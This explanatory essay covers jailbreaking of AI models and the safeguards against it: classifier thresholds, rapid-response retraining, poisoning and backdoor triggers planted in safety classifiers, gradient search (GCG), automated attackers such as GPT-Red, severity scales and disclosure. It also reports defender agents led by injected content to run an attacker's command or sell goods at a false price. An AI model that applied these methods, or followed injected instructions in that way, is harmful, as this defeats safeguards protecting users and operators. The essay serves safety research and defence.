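Security professionals do high-risk work every day. Anthropic explains that their work differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission. A classifier usually can't verify either, because it has only the conversation, and anyone can claim to own a system.

Finding vulnerabilities falls into one of two categories, depending on whether other models could find the same flaw. The classifier therefore has to estimate how hard the flaw is to find, possibly before anyone knows what is wrong with the code. The correct category can also change when another company releases a better model.

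### The price of a safety margin

Anthropic allows for this uncertainty by over-blocking, and the detective-novel example shows why widening this safety margin blocks more and more harmless questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users ask 10,000 questions about the novel, 100 of which are attempts to get the ending. A classifier gives each question a score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold.

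| Threshold | Attempts blocked, of 100 | Honest questions blocked, of 9,900 | Honest share of all blocked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99 | 2,000 | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks 15 more attempts and 450 more honest questions, or 30 honest questions for each extra attempt. Lowering it again to 0.2 blocks only four more attempts, along with 375 more honest questions for each one. The classifier is fairly accurate, but most of the questions it blocks are honest because honest users are so much more common.

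The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can do. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a change of wording lowers every score by 0.2. A direct request for the ending falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the classifier still blocks it. A question about whether the butler survives falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and gets through, but the answer reveals little. Anthropic calls this kind of jailbreak minor, and puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June in that group. A larger drop in the scores would let the direct request through as well. A request in a cipher that the classifier can't decode might score close to zero however harmful it is, so the margin would give no protection.

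Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier release, and many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Its posts about the case don't give a false-alarm rate. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead, so after a false alarm the user usually still gets an answer, but a worse one.

Developers accept these drawbacks because classifiers make attacks much harder. CNAS (2026), an American policy institute, explains that developers have added classifiers to check a model's inputs, outputs and internal activations, so a harmful request has to get past several systems. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that in an earlier Anthropic test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

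### The new classifier

To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognize the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic states that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Fable 5's safeguards now also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, the tasks most similar to the bypass, which asked the model to fix code.

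The 99% is Anthropic's own figure, and the company hasn't published the number of attempts, who or what judged them, or how much the wording varied between them. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the researchers agree that both versions are extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, also reported that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. CAISI's review is a useful outside check but not an independent measurement of the 99%.

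If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, someone who triggers the classifier dozens of times gives the company a good reason to close the account.

More importantly, the high block rate covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones. When OpenAI's models became resistant to gibberish strings, they were no safer against requests phrased in the past tense. Anthropic's classifier may generalize better, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 held up in an independent comparison of four models in July.

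### Retraining on variants of an attack

Developers can make a classifier generalize beyond one reported prompt by training it on many versions of the prompt. Peng and colleagues proposed a systematic way to do this in 2024, called rapid response. It has four steps:

1. A person or an automated check discovers a jailbreak that got past the classifier.
2. Another language model writes several variants of it.
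3. The developer labels the variants unsafe and mixes them with ordinary, safe requests.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the mixture.

If an attacker used a play about a librarian to get the ending of the novel, the variants might be plays about a bookseller, a critic or a publisher. The retrained classifier should recognize the general trick. The method is fast because the developer needs only a few examples of a new attack and doesn't have to retrain the chat model.

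Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses rapid response in its production safeguards and that OpenAI has proposed something similar. Anthropic hasn't said whether it used the method to make the new classifier for Fable 5.

### Poisoning the repair

Huang and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit rapid response because it turns attackers' text into training data. Poisoned pretraining data can reach a model through the open web, but here the attacker only has to submit a jailbreak that the developer will want to train on.

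In this threat model, the attacker controls a small share of the jailbreaks that go into the process. Each of the attacker's jailbreaks must still work and ask for something harmful, or the developer would discard it. The attacker can't change the safe training examples or any labels. The weak point is the model that writes the variants, because a specially prepared jailbreak can influence what it writes.

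The researchers built their own version of rapid response to test this. The classifier was Llama Guard 4, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and versions of Google's Gemini wrote the variants. The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them variants of jailbreaks and half ordinary requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The variants came from 900 original jailbreaks, an average of 3.3 each. To poison 1% of the training set, or 60 examples, the attacker needed to prepare only

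60 / 3.3 ≈ 18 jailbreaks

That is 2% of the originals. The true share of poisoned examples may have been lower, because the model that wrote the variants didn't always do what the attacker wanted.

The first goal was to make the classifier block harmless requests of a chosen kind. The table shows how often it blocked them after 1% poisoning.

| Target | Harmless requests of that kind blocked |
|---|---|
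| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Questions in JSON | 100% |
| Questions in plain text | 91% |
| Questions about professional law | 98% |
| Questions about econometrics | 96% |
| Questions about high-school biology | 47% |
| Questions that mention ChatGPT | 95% |

The unpoisoned classifier blocked almost none of the questions in the format tests. Poisoning mostly affected questions on the targeted topic. Across five school and university subjects, the poisoned classifiers blocked an average of 78% of questions on the chosen subject and 5% on the others. The classifier that blocked mentions of ChatGPT blocked fewer than 12% of the questions that mentioned Claude or Gemini. An attacker could poison a classifier to make a service useless for one profession or stop it from discussing one company, and the developer might take a long time to notice.

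A broader version of the attack made the classifier block up to 88% of ordinary requests, and no company could keep such a classifier in service. The researchers point out that a developer might respond by raising the blocking threshold, which would let more real jailbreaks through. An attacker could therefore get a developer to reduce the safety margin by making the classifier block too many ordinary requests.

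The second goal was to plant a backdoor, so that the classifier would pass harmful requests that contained a trigger. This is harder because the attacker can add only examples labelled unsafe, but wants the classifier to treat requests with the trigger as safe. With 1% poisoning, the classifier missed 87% of general harmful requests when the trigger was present, and 96% in the most successful test. The trigger even worked with kinds of jailbreak that the classifier had just learned to block.

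An ordinary test might not reveal the problem. The researchers trained each classifier until it was at least 90% accurate on held-out examples from every attack method, so a developer who looked only at that score would think the retraining had worked. Comparing false alarms before and after each retraining should expose an attack on all ordinary requests, but it would catch an attack on one company's name only if the test questions included that name. A backdoor is even harder to find without knowing the trigger.

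These results come from a laboratory copy, not Anthropic's system, although Huang is affiliated with both Anthropic and Princeton University. A company may have people read new training examples, or limit how many it takes from one source. In the attack on harmless requests, the poisoned examples are ordinary questions labelled as jailbreaks, which a careful reader could spot. But checking by hand takes time, and speed is the main advantage of rapid response. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. Such programmes are valuable, but if a company trains on the submissions automatically, an attacker can use them to poison the training data.

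### Two scales for the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of its own framework in November.

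Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework score a jailbreak on nearly the same four questions: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone who knows the method can use it, and how easily someone can find out about it. The table compares the two, using Anthropic's draft itself and the account of the Forum's framework in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

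| Feature | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | A rating from low to critical |
| Calculation | Adds the four scores | Scores each question from 0 to 3, then combines a severity score with a likelihood score |
| Role of capability gain | A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0 | Sets both a lower and an upper limit on the rating |
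| Narrowest scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target, with no way to adapt it |
| Adjustments | Assessors can raise the level but not lower it | Not described |
| Status | Early draft | Version 1.0, open to comments until 21 December 2026 |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a well-known database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

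Anthropic's draft and the Forum's approach differ mainly in how much a small capability gain can matter. Suppose a jailbreak gives attackers only slightly more than they already had, but is public, easy to use and works on many kinds of task. Anthropic's draft adds the low score for capability gain to high scores on three other questions, so the total could be fairly high. The Forum's upper limit would keep the rating down. The Forum's approach fits the view that a jailbreak is only as dangerous as the new abilities it provides, while Anthropic's gives more weight to how many people could use them.

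Both scales also make severity depend on who knows about the jailbreak. In Anthropic's draft, a method that a trusted researcher reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, and it gets the full score once it is public. Researchers who publish a method therefore raise its severity, even if they publish because the company ignored their report. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complains that AI companies listen to such reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these companies. A common scale would let both sides argue about severity in the same terms, but it can't settle the dispute if only the company has the evidence needed to score the capability gain.

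The Forum doesn't yet recommend relying on its framework. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft and suggests that Anthropic may have helped write it, but hasn't confirmed this.

### Why Log4Shell scores differently at different dates

Log4Shell is a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used program for recording what other software does. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding this flaw at different times, to show how the same jailbreak can get different scores.

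In simplified form, the capability gain is

gain = what an attacker can do with the jailbreak − what the attacker can do without it

Suppose we rate the ability to find this flaw from 0 to 10. The ratings are invented, but the reasoning follows Anthropic's example.

| Date of the jailbreak | Ability with the jailbreak | Ability without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, before anyone else can find the flaw | 9 | 2 | 7 |
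| Today | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The model does the same thing on both dates. Under the example's assumptions, no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a vast number of computers. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, and the assessment under Anthropic's draft ends at CJS-0.

The 2021 case also shows why Anthropic lets assessors raise a score. If the method worked only on Log4Shell, it would get zero for breadth, and its total score might understate the danger of the discovery. The draft allows a higher level when a jailbreak reveals a new, hard-to-find and critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the method is narrow or unreliable.

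Harm is still possible when a jailbreak scores zero. Some computers may still run the vulnerable version of Log4j, and an attacker could break into them without needing the jailbroken model to find the flaw. The Forum's framework has a similar moving baseline and leaves companies to handle jailbreaks that score zero through their ordinary policies and security practices.

Both scales rate a jailbreak by comparing it with other available tools. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, so jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe. This correctly measures what each jailbreak adds, but it could also weaken the pressure on other companies to repair their models just when attackers have become more capable overall.

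The Amazon bypass's rating depends on the same comparison. If other public models could do everything the bypass unlocked, as Anthropic maintains, its capability gain in June 2026 was zero and its level on the CJS scale was also zero. If the method could also have got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that those models could not, its gain was greater than zero on the day the government acted.

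## How these weaknesses are found

Researchers at Amazon found their bypass within three days of Fable 5's release, while other teams had attacked the same safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The results of a search depend on the searchers' access to the model, how much work they can put in and what they count as a success. The table compares four ways of finding these weaknesses.

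| Route | Access | Main cost | What it usually reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teams and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) | Black-box, sometimes with extra information from the developer | Hours to months of skilled work | Jailbreaks that work on the whole service, classifiers included |
| Gradient search | White-box | Computing time | An input that works, but not why |
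| Study of a model's internals | White-box | Researchers' time and fairly little computing | Which parts of the model refusal depends on |
| AI attackers | Black-box, with many queries | Anything from ordinary conversations to a very large training run | Readable attacks, mostly variations on known ones |

### Gradient search

Zou and colleagues published the best-known gradient search in 2023. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), produces strings of gibberish that make a model comply when an attacker adds them to a request. In the detective-novel example, the program would add a row of arbitrary tokens to the question about the murderer and compute

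loss = −log P("The murderer is", given the question and the added tokens)

If the added tokens raise the probability of that opening from 0.1% to 50%, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.7. Each position could hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, too many to test every replacement, so the program uses gradients to estimate which replacements would lower the loss most. It then tests a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. The method exploits how refusals depend on the first words of an answer, but it doesn't show why a particular string works.

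OpenAI researchers Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red* that such searches often need white-box access and many queries, and that their results do not transfer easily to new models. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that gibberish is also easy to detect, because a filter can block text with a very high perplexity. Developers still use related methods on their own models, since they already have the access they need.

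### What probes can show about causes

Studying a model's internals can lead more directly to a specific weakness. Land and Bartolo found glitch tokens by examining embeddings, and other researchers traced refusals to particular experts in mixture-of-experts models. Researchers can also use internals to test whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. If they share a cause, one repair might stop them all.

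In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. They ran the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict, from the activation at the prompt's last token, whether each jailbreak would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns. The study took about 60 hours on one GPU.

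Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. For each of the ten most successful methods, the researchers then trained probes on data that excluded the method and tested them on it. Average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which the paper describes as lacking safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts.

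Another possible explanation is that the probe only recognizes which method wrote the prompt. If one method succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%, such a probe can predict success with 90% accuracy without detecting anything about why jailbreaks work. It would then fail on a new method even if all the methods share a cause. Success rates in the study did vary this widely, with the median method on the Mistral model succeeding on 26% of requests and the best on over 90%. Balancing successes and failures within each method, as well as overall, would prevent the probe from predicting success by recognizing the method.

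The researchers also changed the models' activations in the direction that the probes associated with jailbreak success. This nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers to plain requests, so that direction does affect compliance. But this result doesn't show that each jailbreak method relies on a different feature.

### Reasoning models as attackers

An AI attacker replaces the human who thinks of new wordings. Hagendorff and colleagues instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine target models through conversation, with no further human help. The attacker had ten turns to get an answer to each of 70 harmful requests, and other models scored the answers for harm on a scale up to 5.

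The study's overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If every pairing had an independent 10% chance of success on each request, this figure would be about 98%. The rates for individual models are more informative, but they are all multiples of one seventieth, which suggests that a request was also counted as a success for a model if any one of several conversations succeeded.

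| Model | Role | Requests with a top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target | 34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 3% |

The conversations made a large difference, since even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to only about 4% of the requests when the researchers sent them directly. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, as an attacker, only 4 of 900 answers got the top score. The researchers conclude that reasoning is essential, but they tested only one attacker without it. Reasoning also isn't enough by itself, because Qwen3 235B, which does reason, often revealed its plan to the target or lost track of its role.

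The attackers mostly used flattery, claims of an educational purpose and hypothetical settings, which were largely the strategies their instructions suggested. The researchers saw little additional creativity, so the study shows that AI attackers can save labour, but not that they discover new kinds of weakness. Training may improve AI attackers. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes "investigator" models that learn to attack through reinforcement learning. Some of these had only a billion parameters but jailbroke much larger models.

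### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a far larger scale. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its further training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. Most of its work is prompt injection, though the training also included jailbreaks of refusals. Wallace and colleagues used self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other:

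1. The program chooses a defender, an ordinary task such as searching the web, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. The attacker can change one thing that the defender will read, such as a search result. It tries drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
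4. The defender performs the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Training updates both models, and the cycle repeats.

When GPT-Red trained against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Training against many defenders pushed it to look for each one's weakness. One of its more complex attacks was a search result that imitated the defender's chain of thought and cited an invented policy. The defender treated this as its own earlier reasoning and ran the attacker's command. This is a form of role spoofing, which GPT-Red found without being told about the weakness.

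Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers and GPT-5.5 on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had one try and no access to the defender, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either. The researchers add that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try. Outside the laboratory, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the AI agent running an office vending machine to sell an expensive item for $0.50.

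OpenAI used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test and 89% in the best one. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4%.

The repair doesn't seem to have carried over to ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 0.91 on a test of injections through search and other tools, up from 0.70 for GPT-5.4. On a test of jailbreaks without the outer safeguards, it did about as well as recent predecessors. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results provisional, but they suggest that a model can get much better at ignoring injected instructions without getting better at resisting jailbreaks by its user.

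### Known techniques in new combinations

A cheaper automated search combines published tricks. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this for FAR.AI in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July. They collected 67 techniques: 23 ways of presenting a request, 21 additions such as an invented persona, 17 changes of encoding or medium, and 6 follow-up messages. These allow more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

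The full test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, the researchers ran the full test only on combinations that had passed two smaller tests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
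|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The numbers of jailbreaks are probably too low, because the automatic judge missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would have an expected score of

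0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10 ≈ 69%

and would fall short of the threshold.

The expert's combinations and the random ones tended to succeed on the same models and in the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on the same weak points but found no new kind of weakness. But the expert had to choose from the same 67 techniques, so the test was unlikely to reveal a weakness that none of those techniques exploits.

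Many universal jailbreaks could exist even if 1,000 random tries find none. Statistically, up to about 0.3% of combinations could still work, or 300,000 out of 100 million. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the results do not certify safety. The researchers also left out all methods that adapt to the target's responses, including GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them for every combination would cost too much.

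*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), written for the security company 0DIN, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the company worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. These figures are 0DIN's own and unverified, and the suspension of Fable 5 cut 0DIN's testing short. They don't contradict FAR.AI's result, because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

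### What expert red teams add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI found them for cyber requests in each of several rounds of safeguard testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before the launch on 9 July. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

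OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 80 years on one GPU, to search for universal jailbreaks with optimization, reinforcement learning and other methods. With the best jailbreak it found, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of security tasks, barely less than the 83.6% it solved without one. With the jailbreak and the safeguards on, it solved 10% at first and 0% after repairs. Four private red teams also tested the safeguards for more than a month.

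Several differences could explain why AISI succeeded where FAR.AI's known techniques failed:

- **Adaptation.** AISI's testers could change an attack after seeing the response. FAR.AI sent fixed prompts.
- **Information.** AISI saw the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that checks conversations, and each classifier's verdict as it came. Ordinary attackers see none of these.
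- **Timing.** FAR.AI tested Sol in the week after its launch, when OpenAI had already blocked the jailbreaks that AISI had reported.

The same thing happened with GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 either. Its searches may have missed weaknesses that experts can find, or OpenAI may have fixed them. To find out which, experts would have to attack the same version FAR.AI tested, with only a customer's access.

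Experience with the defences probably matters as well. *State of Jailbreaks* describes two years in which Davies's team at AISI found universal jailbreaks for most of the leading companies' models and helped fix them. Attacks became more sophisticated as the defences improved. Once an expert has found a jailbreak, it can be easy to use. Zhu and colleagues needed only a simple template to apply each jailbreak they had collected to a new question.

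### Transfer between models

If a jailbreak works on several models, those models share a weakness. This is compatible with Kirch's conclusion that different jailbreaks have different causes, because models trained in similar ways may share several weaknesses.

An attack's exact wording often transfers poorly to other models. Gibberish strings made for another model rarely worked on GPT-4o, and Misrouter rarely worked on hosted services. When Wallace's team trained an early GPT-Red against nine defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight, many of the attacks failed.

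Jailbreak techniques transfer better than the exact wording of prompts. Timm and colleagues took ideas from public sources but wrote new prompts for them, since companies tend to block the published wording. Three of their techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in all five areas, while others helped only in some areas. This comparison covers only the two models with weak safeguards, so it doesn't show which techniques would transfer to Fable 5 or Sol.

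Repairs give better evidence than probes about whether jailbreaks share a cause. Qi's repair for prefilling also helped against gibberish strings, but Edelman's training against misleading style did little against forged markers. Some groups of jailbreaks therefore seem to share a weakness, but no single weakness explains them all.

### Reporting and publishing

When a researcher reports a transferable jailbreak to only one company, other companies' users remain exposed. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper argue that the reporting system makes this worse. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons, researchers had to be admitted to a bug bounty and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed,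 and neither programme clearly allowed researchers to warn other companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, which makes Grok, and received only an automatic reply.

Companies have a good reason for some secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak before the weakness is fixed would help attackers. Software companies traditionally set an embargo of a few months, after which the researcher can publish. Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to that practice. It doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets them inform other companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

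Google objects that such programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. AISI's experience with Sol partly supports both sides. OpenAI responded to every report before launch, but AISI still expects to find similar jailbreaks. Reports are clearly useful, but an embargo depends on a definite repair date, and a jailbreak may not have one.

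Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, inform every affected company and the relevant governments, and coordinate publication. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre, but the tool depends on the companies' cooperation. A clearinghouse would also need strong security, because it would hold many working jailbreaks.

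FAR.AI's results show that random combinations of known tricks can jailbreak a leading model for $58, so a paper presenting one more combination with a high success rate teaches researchers little. A paper can contribute more by testing an explanation, as Lin and colleagues did for the added space, or by revealing a gap that developers haven't yet fixed, as the past-tense attack did.
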